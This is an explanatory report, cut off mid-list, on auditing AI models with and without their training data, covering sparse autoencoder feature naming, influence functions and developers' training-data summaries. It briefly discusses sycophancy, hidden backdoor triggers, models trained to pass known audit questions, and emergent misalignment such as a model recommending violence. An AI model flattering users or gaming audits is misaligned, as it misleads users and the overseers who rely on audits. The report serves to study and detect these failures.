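# Letting outside auditors check AI models against restricted training data

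## Why would an auditor need a model's training data, and what stands in the way?

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. The company that builds it, the developer, feeds an enormous amount of text and other material through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers, its weights, until the predictions improve. No one writes the model's rules by hand. All the material used is the model's training data. An auditor is a person or organisation outside the developer that examines the model and reports on it, such as whether it treats some groups worse than others or tells people what they want to hear.

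In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a model learns grammar, facts and a range of styles from text gathered in bulk. Post-training uses smaller, more carefully chosen datasets: worked examples of good answers, and pairs of answers to the same request, labelled to show which is better. These later stages turn a predictor of text into an assistant with a recognisable manner.

Few developers publish the exact size of their training data. The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, published the figures for its Olmo 3 models, and *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) converts them into storage sizes. Pretraining used 5.93 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or 23.7 terabytes. An intermediate stage used 150 billion tokens, and post-training used 45 billion, or 180 gigabytes. At about three-quarters of a word per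 token, someone reading 250 words a minute without sleep would need more than 30,000 years to read the pretraining text and about 250 to read the post-training text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reproduces the recipe for two of the post-training steps, which use 2.1 million worked examples and then 150,000 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair to accept and one to reject. About 302,000 of the worked examples come from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between people and a chatbot.

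Olmo 3's pretraining text came from web pages, scientific PDFs, code, mathematics problems and encyclopaedic writing, according to its makers, whom the programmer Simon Willison quotes in a blog post. Commercial developers add material that nobody else can download. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), which covers the model Claude Opus 5, lists commercially licensed datasets, "acquired physical texts", chats and coding sessions from users who allow it, and text that other models generated. It also lists preference data for reinforcement learning, a post-training method that rewards some answers over others. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes a similar mixture, plus work that experienced professionals produced for training. Both developers ticked the form's highest box for text, more than 10 trillion tokens, so the true amounts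 could be far larger.

### A feature called "praise for the user"

While a model processes a passage, every token gives rise to a long list of numbers inside the network, its internal activity. The individual numbers seldom track anything a person could name, because the network packs many patterns into the same few thousand of them. A feature is a direction or unit in this activity that responds to a recognisable pattern in the input, such as French text, a date or a compliment. To find features, researchers train a second, small network, a sparse autoencoder, to rebuild each list of numbers *x* as a weighted sum:

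x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here *b* is a constant, each *d* is a fixed direction (one per feature), and each *f* measures how strongly that feature responds at this token. Training penalises both errors in rebuilding *x* and the total of the *f*s. The second penalty drives nearly all the *f*s to zero, so a handful of features account for each token. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, rank the method among the most promising for looking inside models and note that researchers have scaled it to a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet.

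A sparse autoencoder yields directions without names. A person, or another model, supplies the name after reading the feature's top-activating examples: the passages, in some body of text, on which it responds most strongly. Take an invented case. An auditor is examining a chat assistant and comes upon a feature that behaves like this:

| Passage | Strength of response |
|---|---|
| "What a perceptive question, you clearly know this field." | 9.4 |
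| "You have done a wonderful job on this draft." | 8.8 |
| "Good catch, you spotted what most people miss." | 8.1 |
| "The committee praised the bridge's designer." | 0.6 |
| "Water boils at a lower temperature in the mountains." | 0 |

The auditor labels the feature "praise for the user". Any competent model needs some way to represent compliments, so the feature alone is no cause for concern. But the auditor is worried about sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its users, and wants to know whether the training data rewarded flattery.

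### Three kinds of access

How far the auditor gets depends on what the developer opens up. Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, distinguished these kinds of access:

| Access | What the auditor gets | Use in the praise case |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | The ability to send inputs and study the outputs | Count how often the assistant flatters test users |
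| White-box | Weights, internal activity, and the ability to train the model further | Find the feature and measure its effect on answers |
| Outside-the-box | Information about development and use: methods, code, documentation, training data, internal test results | Check whether the preferred answers were the flattering ones |

Some forms of access fall between black-box and white-box. The auditor may see part of the model's internal activity, or run analyses on the weights without being able to copy them.

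An auditor who can only query a model has to guess which inputs matter, because there are too many to test. The audit also misses faults that ordinary test sets miss, such as hidden triggers. The choice of questions biases the result, and a developer who knows the questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much, because the reasons language models give tend not to match the process that produced the answer. Queries can reveal a failure, but without further assumptions no finite number of them can rule one out.

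One example is sycophancy, such as a model answering differently once a user has mentioned being conservative or liberal. An auditor who can only query the model can collect answers and look for pandering. With access to the model's internal activity, the auditor can also train a classifier to predict from it whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the classifier fails, that is stronger evidence against this form of sycophancy than any number of innocent answers.

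Not everyone accepts that auditors need so much access. Casper and colleagues report that Google, lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than direct access to source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. They call the claim unsubstantiated. Tlaie and Farrell, who favour deeper access, point out that an evaluator can measure a model's bias through its internals without any proprietary data. That seems right, and it narrows the case for access to training data. An auditor can establish from the model alone that an assistant flatters users, and even which feature is involved, but the training data can help explain why.

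Casper and colleagues say that access to a model's weights is no substitute for access to its training data. In their scheme, auditors can evaluate data only with outside-the-box access. Their evidence comes from audits of openly available datasets, in which researchers found hateful, sexual and child-abuse material that others had overlooked. Those audits show that inspecting data uncovers bad content, but they don't test whether it helps auditors name features better. Few outsiders have had the access needed to test that. Tlaie and Farrell reported in March 2025 that external assessments were still mostly black-box. Some developers gave selected outsiders deeper access during 2026.

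### What the auditor would ask of the data

With the training data to hand, the auditor of the flattering assistant would put three questions to it.

*Is the label right?* The feature may respond to praise for the user, but it may just as well respond to the opening line of a customer-service reply, or to any warm sentence addressed to "you", including advertising copy and sarcasm. An auditor without the training data has to take the top-activating examples from a proxy corpus, a different body of text used in its place, which may contain few of the passages needed to distinguish these possibilities.

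An auditor may need the training data to find out where a model's feature for praise came from. Pretraining alone could produce the feature without anyone having rewarded flattery, because letters, forum posts and self-help books are full of compliments. Post-training could then have taught the assistant to use it. If the ratings favoured flattery, the developer can change how it collects them, but there may be nothing in the ratings to change if ordinary prose explains the feature. Training data attribution methods estimate which training examples shaped a behaviour, but they require access to the examples.

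An auditor needs to know how common a pattern is, because one flattering answer with a high rating proves very little. Suppose a dataset has 150,000 pairs of answers, as in Olmo 3, and 4,000 of them set a flattering answer against a plain one. If the flattering answer won 2,000 times, the ratings were neutral. If it won 3,200 times, or 80 per cent, they rewarded flattery or something that tends to accompany it, such as length or a friendly tone. A few excerpts chosen by the developer would not show which was true, so the auditor needs a count over the whole dataset or over a sample that the developer did not pick.

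### What stands in the way

Copyright is one obstacle, because much of the material belongs to other people, and a researcher who copies it or gets around a developer's terms may face a legal claim. Privacy is another, since web pages and user conversations contain details about people who never agreed to an auditor reading them. Developers also treat their choice of sources, filters and proportions as a trade secret that a leak could reveal to competitors. The data is also too large to read in full, so any audit has to rely on searches, samples and counts, which need computing power close to where the data is stored.

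*AI System Access For Researchers and Other Third Parties* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications and information agency, describes the first three as risks to manage. The agency concluded that these risks call for vetting researchers and limiting what they see, and did not treat them as grounds for refusing access altogether. The risks are also not hypothetical, since OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* acknowledges that the company's training data may include copyrighted works and personal information.

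### How little developers publish

A California law in force since January 2026 requires OpenAI's summary, which runs to a few paragraphs. The summary gives the size of the company's datasets as "trillions of tokens" and doesn't identify any source. The EU's AI Act has a similar rule, and its enforcement began on 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) presents the form for the EU summary as a "common minimal baseline".

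The most complete record of the results is *GPAI Training Transparency*, a regularly updated scoreboard from the AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin. The group has found 80 European summaries and graded 64 of them from A+ to F. By its preliminary analysis, another 46 models should have a summary but don't. GPT-6 Astra gets C+ for transparency and D+ for usefulness, and the summary that covers Claude Mythos 5.1 and Fable 5.1 gets C and D+. These grades measure something slightly different from what an auditor needs. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the rule is meant to help people exercise their rights, above all in copyright and data protection, so a summary could earn an A without explaining the praise feature.

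The public summaries leave out basic information. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (AI Accountability Lab, 2026) reports that no developer had named the specific websites it crawled. Most cite Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, without saying which dated release they used, so an outsider cannot look up which pages were included. In its later summary for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists types of site, such as "legal and government resources", where the form asks for the most relevant domain names. On the auditor's question, Anthropic discloses that it used preference data and that feedback from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons may go into training, but it doesn't say how many ratings it used or which answers were preferred.

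An older but broader measure supports this. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 developers on 100 indicators and found an average of about 41, down from 58 a year earlier. Part of that fall reflects a harder test, since 55 of the indicators were new. But scores for what goes into a model (data, computing power, methods) were low even without that comparison, averaging 9.2 out of 34. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI each scored at most 3, and Midjourney and Mistral scored zero. Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*, which details the company's Index scores, gives it one point out of 20 for data, for naming its web crawler and explaining how sites can opt out. The report lists whether any third party has direct access to the data as "Not disclosed".

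Some developers are much more transparent. IBM scored 95 on the Index, and AI Accountability Lab gives top marks to the French company Pleias and high marks to Apertus, a public Swiss model. Anyone can download Olmo 3's training data and try out an audit on it. The developers of the best-known commercial assistants disclose less, and Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, argues that copyright lawsuits give them a reason to stay vague.

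Orr also objects that even full disclosure of a dataset's contents would reveal little about why anyone chose that data. In the case of the flattering assistant, a complete file of ratings might show that flattering answers won four times out of five. The auditor would also need the raters' instructions to find out whether the developer had asked for that.

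## Does a feature's apparent meaning depend on which text it is tested on?

The auditor might have given the "praise for the user" feature a different name after testing it on a different proxy corpus. Researchers have measured this effect since 2021. Their results suggest that a broad public corpus prevents many naming errors, but that several others would remain even if the auditor had all the model's training data.

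### How a feature gets its name

A sparse autoencoder has two halves. The encoder computes how strongly each feature responds at a token, and the decoder rebuilds the model's internal activity from those responses. With *x*, *f*, *d* and *b* as before, the standard equations, which Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) set out in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, are:

f = σ(Ex + c)

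x̂ = Df + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + αR(f)

*E* is a grid of weights with one row per feature. Multiplying it by *x* gives each feature a raw score, which the constants *c* shift up or down. The function σ then sets most of the scores to zero, producing *f*. One common version of σ zeroes every negative score, and another keeps only the *k* largest scores. The columns of *D* are the directions *d*, and *x̂* is the rebuilt version of *x*.

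The loss *L* is the sum of the squared differences between *x* and *x̂* plus a penalty on activity, *R(f)*, weighted by α. The penalty can be, for example, the sum of all the responses. In their main experiment, Gerasimov and colleagues use 16,384 features and let 64 respond at each token. Training adjusts *E*, *c*, *D* and *b* until the average loss over a body of text is small, so the choice of text affects the features before anyone names them.

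Naming is a separate job. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built a widely used open-source procedure for it:

1. They run a sample of text through the model, 10 million tokens in their main set-up, in stretches of 256 tokens.
2. At every token they record which features respond and how strongly.
3. For each feature they collect 40 short passages that activate it, and mark the tokens responsible.
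4. A language model reads the passages and proposes a label. A person could do the same, but not for millions of features.
5. A language model receives the label and a new mix of passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The share of correct answers is the label's detection score. Guessing gives about 0.5.

In the third step, the example passages can be either the strongest ones or a sample from the whole range of strengths. Labels based only on the strongest passages tend to be clear but too narrow. For one feature, these passages led to a label about buffers, things that separate or protect, which scored 0.74. Passages from the whole range also included "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the resulting label scored 0.93. The wider sample gave better scores on average, but it can also make a label vaguer. For another feature, the strongest passages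 were plainly about food and leftovers (0.89), while the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and possession (0.54).

The auditor's choice of text matters for training the autoencoder, collecting the examples and scoring the label. If all three steps use the same unusual corpus, the score will not show whether the label holds for other text.

### Neuron 221

The worry goes back to *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), in which Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues examined BERT, an early language model from Google. They studied neurons, the individual numbers in the model's internal activity, taking one reading per sentence from the final layer. Their 624,712 sentences came from four corpora: Quora questions, Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, a random sample of English Wikipedia, and online novels.

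The Quora questions that most strongly activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". The top Wikipedia sentences opened with a date and reported an event, such as a Battle of Britain pilot ramming a German bomber. In the top sentences from novels, characters pulled out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie. A researcher with only one of these corpora would have seen a consistent pattern and given the neuron a misleading name.

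Like neuron 221, other neurons appeared to change meaning with the corpus. Annotators judged sets of ten sentences without knowing whether the sentences were the strongest examples or a random draw. Both annotators found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets for neurons, against 4 of 29 sets of randomly drawn sentences, so they were not simply imagining the patterns. But the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora. Directions that the researchers picked at random looked just as meaningful as neurons, with patterns in 27 of 33 sets.

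Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion partly to the corpora, each of which covers a narrow range of language. A simple classifier could identify which corpus a sentence came from using BERT's activity. BERT also places similar sentences close together, so the ten sentences furthest along any direction tend to be neighbours and share a topic, even when the direction as a whole does not track that topic. Some annotators were also much more likely than others to see a pattern.

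Some meanings held across corpora. The researchers checked whether particular words became steadily more or less common as a neuron's activity rose. In each corpus, 23 to 30 per cent of neuron-word pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9 per cent showed one in all four corpora, though that is far more than would be expected by chance.

BERT's developers trained it on English Wikipedia and the same collection of online novels. Two of the three readings of neuron 221 therefore came from the model's own training sources, yet they disagreed. An auditor who received a genuine but one-sided portion of the training data could have made the same mistake.

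### What a proxy corpus does to autoencoder features

Autoencoder features are easier to interpret than single neurons, but a proxy corpus can still fail to activate some of them, which leaves auditors with no examples from which to label those features. Paulo and colleagues measured this on Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google, using an autoencoder with about 131,000 features. On 10 million tokens of RedPajama-v2, a public web corpus, 30 per cent of the features activated no more than 200 times and 15 per cent never activated.

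They then tried the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, without its copyrighted parts, and described it as closer to the training data. The share of features that activated fewer than 200 times fell to 15 per cent, and only 1 per cent never activated. Longer passages also helped. With 1,024 tokens at a time, 5 per cent of features never activated on RedPajama, so some apparent gaps in the corpus came from cutting the text too short. The better result on the corpus without copyrighted text is encouraging for an auditor worried about copyright.

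Among the features that responded, the choice of corpus made little difference to label quality. The median detection score was 0.74 with RedPajama and 0.76 with the Pile. However, a good score on one corpus does not guarantee a good score on another.

There is some evidence that features keep their meanings on unfamiliar material. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2026), a study of Claude 3 Sonnet that first appeared in 2024, found that features from an autoencoder trained only on text also responded to images. A feature for security vulnerabilities responded both to discussion of them and to vulnerable code. The paper describes these observations as very preliminary. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize* found that features for whether a question can be answered transferred inconsistently from one dataset to another.

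The model can also generate the proxy text itself. In *FaithfulSAE*, Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025) prompted each model with only a start-of-document marker and let it generate text, mostly around 100 million tokens. They trained autoencoders on this text and compared them with autoencoders trained on the Pile and on FineWeb, a public web collection. In one test, they retrained the autoencoders from a different random start and measured how many of the same features came back. For Llama 3.2 3B, an open model from Meta, 22 per cent came back with either web corpus and 18 per cent with the model's own text. The self-generated text did worst in four of the five models. In the fifth, GPT-2, it narrowly beat FineWeb.

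Self-generated text did better on another test, producing fewer "fake features" in five of seven models. Fake features are those that respond to more than a tenth of random strings of tokens. The exceptions were two Pythia models, which were trained entirely on the Pile. Cho and colleagues think the overlap between the Pile and the comparison text explains them. If they are right, this is a small point in favour of real training data, although the study did not test whether anyone could name the features better.

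A badly mismatched corpus does more harm. Pythia 2.8B never went through instruction training, and when Cho and colleagues trained its autoencoder on FLAN, a collection of instructions and answers, only 13 per cent of features reappeared, against 29 per cent with text the model had generated itself. The reverse mismatch, between a chat model and web text, is closer to the auditor's problem. *SAEs are highly dataset dependent*, a preliminary report on a small chat model, Qwen 1.5 0.5B Chat, concerns the direction in the model's activity that governs whether it refuses a request. An autoencoder trained on the Pile could not break this direction down into a few meaningful features, but one trained on chat data did better. An auditor who used only web text might therefore never find a clean feature for praise in a chat assistant, and would need conversations, though not necessarily the developer's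 own.

OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes three features that, on pretraining text, seemed to represent sarcastic advice, satire, and sarcasm in fiction. On LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, all three responded most strongly to instructions to act as a sarcastic assistant. Based on the chat results, the researchers grouped them as parts of a "sarcastic persona".

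### Same data, different features

Even with the right text, an autoencoder can learn different features each time it is trained. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two autoencoders on the same model, with the same text in the same order, changing only the random starting values. They then paired up the features and counted a pair as shared if both the encoder weights and the decoder directions pointed nearly the same way (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, where 1 means the same direction). They found that 42 per cent of features were shared for Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent for a larger autoencoder on Llama 3 8B.

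The Pythia experiment used text from the Pile, the model's own training corpus, so access to the real data does not solve this problem. A good label also does not guarantee that a feature will appear in another autoencoder. One feature, whose label described abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.87 but no counterpart in the other autoencoder.

Later work makes the problem look less serious. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2 and found that the average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. This does not contradict the 42 per cent figure, because they used a different model and matched features by direction alone. The features that almost never reappeared tended to respond to word fragments or punctuation, and removing them barely affected the model's predictions. Together, these rare features covered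 much the same region of the model's activity in every run, but each autoencoder divided that region differently. An auditor can therefore put some trust in a feature that recurs across runs, but should be wary of basing a finding on one that appeared only once.

An autoencoder's features also depend on how much text it is trained on. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared small training runs with a run on 500 million tokens of FineWeb. In one Gemma autoencoder, 2 per cent of the features closely matched those of the large run after training on 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent did after 50 million. More data did not reliably improve the features' labels. Choosing more varied data, by picking samples of the model's activity that lay far apart, gave better label scores than random choice in 79 per cent of comparisons. An auditor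 can get both quantity and variety from public text.

### Labels that fail for other reasons

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 look at why labels go wrong, and most of the causes they find have little to do with secret data. Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested public labels for Gemma 3 27B on 300 sentences in English, Russian and Serbian. People write Serbian in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet, so the same sentence can change script without changing a word. Karne took features that responded to a sentence in English and to a paraphrase of it in Russian, and that had labels about meaning, such as "Olympic athletes". The test was whether each feature still responded, at the sentence's last token, when the form changed. In the deepest layer Karne tested, the features failed to respond this often:

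| Form of the sentence | Missed |
|---|---|
| Reworded English | 7.3% |
| Original Russian | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 34.6% |

The selection favoured English and Russian, so the gap between those languages and Serbian may be overestimated. This bias doesn't affect the gap between the two scripts. In a manual check, Karne found that the labels mostly fitted their own top examples, so an auditor would see no sign of a problem in the label.

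The misses match the likely mix of languages in the training data. English accounts for 40 to 45 per cent of pages in recent Common Crawl releases and Serbian for less than 0.3 per cent. The real training data could confirm this explanation, but it would not have produced better labels by itself, because a sample from it would presumably also be mostly English and the top examples would have the same gap. Karne exposed the fault with purpose-made sentences, without using any training data.

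Other labels are too broad. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a feature that the public directory Neuronpedia had labelled as web development instructions. Texts generated from that label did not activate the feature, because it responded to material about one programming language, Dart. *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability* (2026) found only 235 different labels among 722 features labelled by human annotators. "Plural nouns" covered 101 features, though the annotators' notes tied some of these to algebra or science. According to *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), automatic labels are usually 10 to 20 tokens long, which leaves little room for such distinctions.

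A feature sometimes fails to activate on text that fits its label. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) used a language model to write new passages resembling a feature's examples, then counted how many activated the feature. Some features with clear examples activated on few of the new passages, even though their labels describe what the examples have in common.

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to separate these causes. Three experts used a visual tool to review labels for 16,384 features of Gemma 2 9B, and judged 45 to 51 per cent of the features well explained. Most of the rest, about 43 to 46 per cent of all features, responded to passages with no visible pattern. Far fewer failures were due to the labelling model. In a few cases, two features split one pattern arbitrarily. For example, one responded to words beginning with "sta"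 except "state", which had its own feature. Automatic scores were a poor substitute for the experts' review. On a reference set, a method that relied on scores alone classed 58 per cent of the patternless features as well explained.

These percentages are rough, because each expert judged only about 100 features by hand and a fairly inaccurate classifier extended the judgements to the rest. Kim and colleagues attribute the patternless features to the autoencoder, but they took all the examples from one public source. Some of those features might look coherent on text that the source lacks. The study did not test other corpora, so its results don't show how many.

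### Which errors would the training data remove?

These results suggest a rough division. The entries on features that respond only to unpublished text are inferred, because none of the studies had a commercial model's training data for comparison.

| Error | Broad public corpus | The model's own training data |
|---|---|---|
| Examples from one narrow kind of text, as with neuron 221 | Removes much of it | Removes much of it, if the sample spans all the sources |
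| Feature silent because a familiar kind of text is missing | Removes most of it, once the auditor adds that kind of text | Removes it |
| Feature responds only to unpublished text | Leaves it | Removes it, if the auditor can find the text |
| Label fails in rarer languages or scripts | Leaves much of it; purpose-made tests work better | Likely to repeat the same imbalance |
| Label too vague | Leaves it | Leaves it |
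| Features change from one autoencoder to the next | Leaves it | Leaves it |
| No visible pattern in the examples | Unknown | Unknown |

The argument that auditors need the real training data to name features therefore rests mostly on features that respond to text only the developer has, such as a licensed archive, writing in the house style of paid writers, or a hidden trigger phrase. About 1 per cent of Gemma features did not activate on the Pile, which gives a hint of how few features a good proxy might miss entirely. The share that would be misnamed could be higher, because a feature can respond to public text and still be used mainly on other text.

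Access alone would not be enough to find these features, because an auditor would still have to sample the data, as Paulo and colleagues did. A phrase that occurs a thousand times in Olmo 3's 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining text has only about a 1 in 600 chance of appearing in a random sample of 10 million tokens. Most of the sample would be ordinary web pages, much like the proxy. To do better, the auditor would need to search the whole dataset or go straight to the smaller post-training files.

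### Testing "praise for the user"

The auditor can check a good deal of the label without the developer's data. Labelling costs about $200 per million features by Paulo and colleagues' estimate, with scoring extra, so repeating it on web text, novels and public chat logs is affordable. If the top examples are compliments in all of them, the label has passed the test that neuron 221 failed. A second autoencoder would show whether the feature comes back. After that, the auditor can write sentences that separate the rival explanations:

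| Test sentence | A strong response would suggest |
|---|---|
| "You have misunderstood the question." | The feature tracks sentences addressed to "you" |
| "Thank you for contacting us about your order." | It tracks polite openings |
| "The reviewer called her essay superb." | It tracks praise for anyone |
| "Brilliant, you've broken it again." | It tracks words of praise, sincere or not |

Testing the feature on the same compliment in several languages would show how broadly its label applies. If the feature responds in English but not in Serbian, "praise for the user in English" is a better label, and an audit that relied on the feature to detect flattery would miss Serbian flattery.

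The developer's post-training data could still change the name an auditor gives a feature. Suppose the answers that raters preferred tended to open with a compliment and then restate the question, and the feature responds to that combination. Web text would contain few examples, but the finished assistant presumably writes in that style, so the auditor could collect thousands of its answers and notice the pattern. (Cho and colleagues did not try self-generated text on chat models, so it is unclear how well this works.) Rejected answers are harder to replace, because training has taught the assistant to avoid them and its own output will contain few. If the feature responds just as strongly to the compliments in rejected answers, or to some fault that usually came with them, the auditor may need the developer's pairs of preferred and rejected answers to see it.

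## What can auditors learn with the training data that they would miss without it?

Suppose the auditor has tested the "praise for the user" feature on many kinds of text and is satisfied that the name fits. The name describes what the feature responds to but doesn't explain why the assistant flatters people. The cause could lie in the ratings, the worked examples that came before them, or ordinary prose. The surest way to find out is to retrain the model without the suspect examples and see what changes. Doing that for every suspect would cost far too much with a large model, so researchers usually begin by estimating the effect of removing them.

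### Estimating the effect of one example

The standard estimate is the influence function, which comes from statistical work of the 1970s. For a training example *z* and any measurable behaviour *f*, the formula is:

I(z, f) = −∇f(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here θ stands for the model's weights, and the loss L(z, θ) measures how badly the model predicts the example z. The symbol ∇ denotes a list of slopes, one per weight, showing how fast a quantity changes as each weight changes. The Hessian, *H*, is a table of curvatures showing how the slopes of the average loss over the training data change as the weights change.

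The formula comes from imagining a small change to the training data. Training moves the weights towards a low point of the average loss, where the slopes are zero. If the example *z* counted more by a small amount ε, the low point would shift by about −εH⁻¹∇L(z, θ). Multiplying the shift by the slopes of *f* and dividing by ε gives the rate at which the behaviour changes.

Suppose an invented model has a single parameter, and *f* measures how readily it gives compliments. If the slope of the loss on one example is −2, the curvature is 4 and the slope of *f* is 3, the example's influence is −3 × ¼ × (−2) = 1.5. The positive score means the example encourages compliments. Giving the example an extra weight of 0.01 in training would raise *f* by about 0.015.

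The derivation assumes that training reached a low point in the loss, which seldom happens with large models, and that the loss curves smoothly around that point. The Hessian for a model with 8 billion weights would have 64 billion billion entries, so researchers use EK-FAC, an approximation that works layer by layer with much smaller matrices. An auditor needs the weights as well as the data, because each score requires running the training example through the model and computing gradients.

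### Tracing one part of a model

Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, adapted the formula to a single internal unit. The researcher chooses the unit, writes a function *f* that measures how well it does its job, and restricts the calculation to the unit's own weights, marked here by *u*:

I(z, u) = −∇ᵤf(θ)ᵀ Hᵤ⁻¹ ∇ᵤL(z, θ)

This takes much less computation, but it leaves out any effect an example has on the unit through other parts of the model.

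The main tests concern attention heads, components that let a model use information from earlier tokens while it processes the current one. One type, the induction head, continues patterns. If "Ada Lovelace" has appeared once in a passage, an induction head helps the model predict "Lovelace" after the next "Ada". Chen and colleagues also studied a simpler type that attends to the previous token.

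The researchers retrained four Pythia models, with 14, 31, 70 and 160 million weights. For the induction head in the smallest model, they scored about a million training samples from the period in which the head formed and selected the top 100,000. They then repeated that period of training with the selected samples either masked or duplicated. As a control, they did the same with an equal number of random samples. The interventions affected at most about 10 per cent of the samples.

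Masking the high-scoring samples delayed or weakened the heads, and duplicating them made the heads appear sooner. The random changes had almost no effect. As a further control, the researchers tested samples with the same repeated word pairs and triples. These also had less effect than the high-scoring samples, so the method does more than find repetition. Many of the influential samples look like junk to a human reader: encoded colour settings, rows of coordinates, a short meaningless string repeated over and over. An auditor skimming the data for plausible causes would probably have skipped them.

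The influential samples changed how soon the heads appeared, but the rest of the data was enough to produce them eventually. The top 10 per cent of samples accounted for up to half of the total positive influence, yet the heads ended up about equally strong whether the researchers masked or duplicated the influential samples. An induction head kept developing even when they masked 95 per cent of the samples in part of the training.

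The evidence is preliminary for sparse autoencoder features, such as the one for praise. Chen and colleagues show top-scoring samples for two features of the 70-million-weight model. One feature's samples are full of mathematical notation and the other's are full of line breaks, which matches what the features appear to represent. The researchers did not retrain without those samples. The calculation for a feature also uses the autoencoder's encoder and decoder weights, which are not part of the model, so it is less clear what a high score shows about the model's own training.

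Computing power is a further limit. Even with these tiny models, the researchers did not have enough of it to score the whole pretraining corpus. Scoring samples for OLMo 2 7B, an earlier model from the makers of Olmo 3, took 384 hours on a specialised chip, compared with about 12 for the smallest Pythia. The researchers did no retraining on a model as large as OLMo 2 7B. With a commercial model, an auditor could more realistically hope to score the post-training files than the pretraining text.

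### From single answers to concepts

An influence function usually measures how training examples affect one particular answer, and the top results often resemble that answer in wording more than in meaning. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead measures their effect on a direction in the model's internal activity. The direction can be a sparse autoencoder feature, so an auditor could in principle find which examples strengthened a feature for "praise for the user", not just which ones made a single flattering reply more likely.

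In one case, a model recommended violence to someone who wanted revenge, and also mentioned identity checks and privacy. The ordinary method traced this response to training text about legal terms, tax relief and dining. Concept Influence traced it to text about oppression, conspiracy theories and crime, nearly all of it from the harmful half of the training set.

To test the rankings, Kowal and colleagues trained small models on four datasets, each half sound and half flawed. The flaws were bad medical advice, insecure code, mathematical mistakes and extreme opinions. Training on such material can make a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. When they removed the top-scoring examples and retrained, the bad behaviour fell sharply. Training on only the top 10 or 20 per cent could make a model behave worse than training on everything. Concept Influence separated the examples better than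 ordinary influence functions, with about the same amount of computation.

Two shortcuts avoid the slopes and curvatures. With *v* for the direction and *a* for the model's activity, they are:

Vector filter: v · a(training answer)

Projection difference: v · [a(training answer) − a(model's own answer)]

The vector filter measures how strongly the concept is present in an example. It can overrate examples that teach the model little because they resemble what it would have written anyway, and the projection difference corrects for this. On 1,000 examples, the vector filter took 57 seconds and Concept Influence took 1,170, not counting the preparation of the Hessian. At those rates, 260,000 examples would take about four hours with the vector filter and three and a half days with Concept Influence. The shortcuts became less reliable when the training material was far removed from the behaviour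 in question, and the vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematical mistakes.

The shortcut did better on OpenAssistant, a real collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and rated. Training on the whole English part raised a model's harmfulness score from 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training on only the 5 per cent that the vector filter ranked safest gave a score of 0.8 with no loss of ability. The reduction in data is impressive, although training on the whole English part did only slight harm.

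### What Goodfire found in Olmo 3's preference data

The closest thing to an audit of real preference data is *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026), from Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools. It examined Dolci, the open preference data behind Olmo 3, in a version with about 260,000 pairs. *Olmo 3* (2025) explains that some pairs came from a rule of thumb and others from the judgements of a GPT model. Dolci's makers knew that preference data tends to reward long-winded answers and took steps to correct for that.

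Bhalla and colleagues looked for side effects that nobody had anticipated. They worked mainly with Llama 3.1 8B and proceeded as follows:

1. They gave the model basic assistant training, then trained a sparse autoencoder on its activity, using public chat logs and web text.
2. They ran both answers in every Dolci pair through the model and recorded which features responded.
3. They grouped features that tend to respond together, and grouped pairs whose answers cover similar subjects.
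4. For each combination, they computed how much more often the features appeared in preferred answers than in rejected ones, and subtracted the same figure for the rest of the dataset.
5. They trained the model on the pairs and checked whether its answers had changed as predicted.

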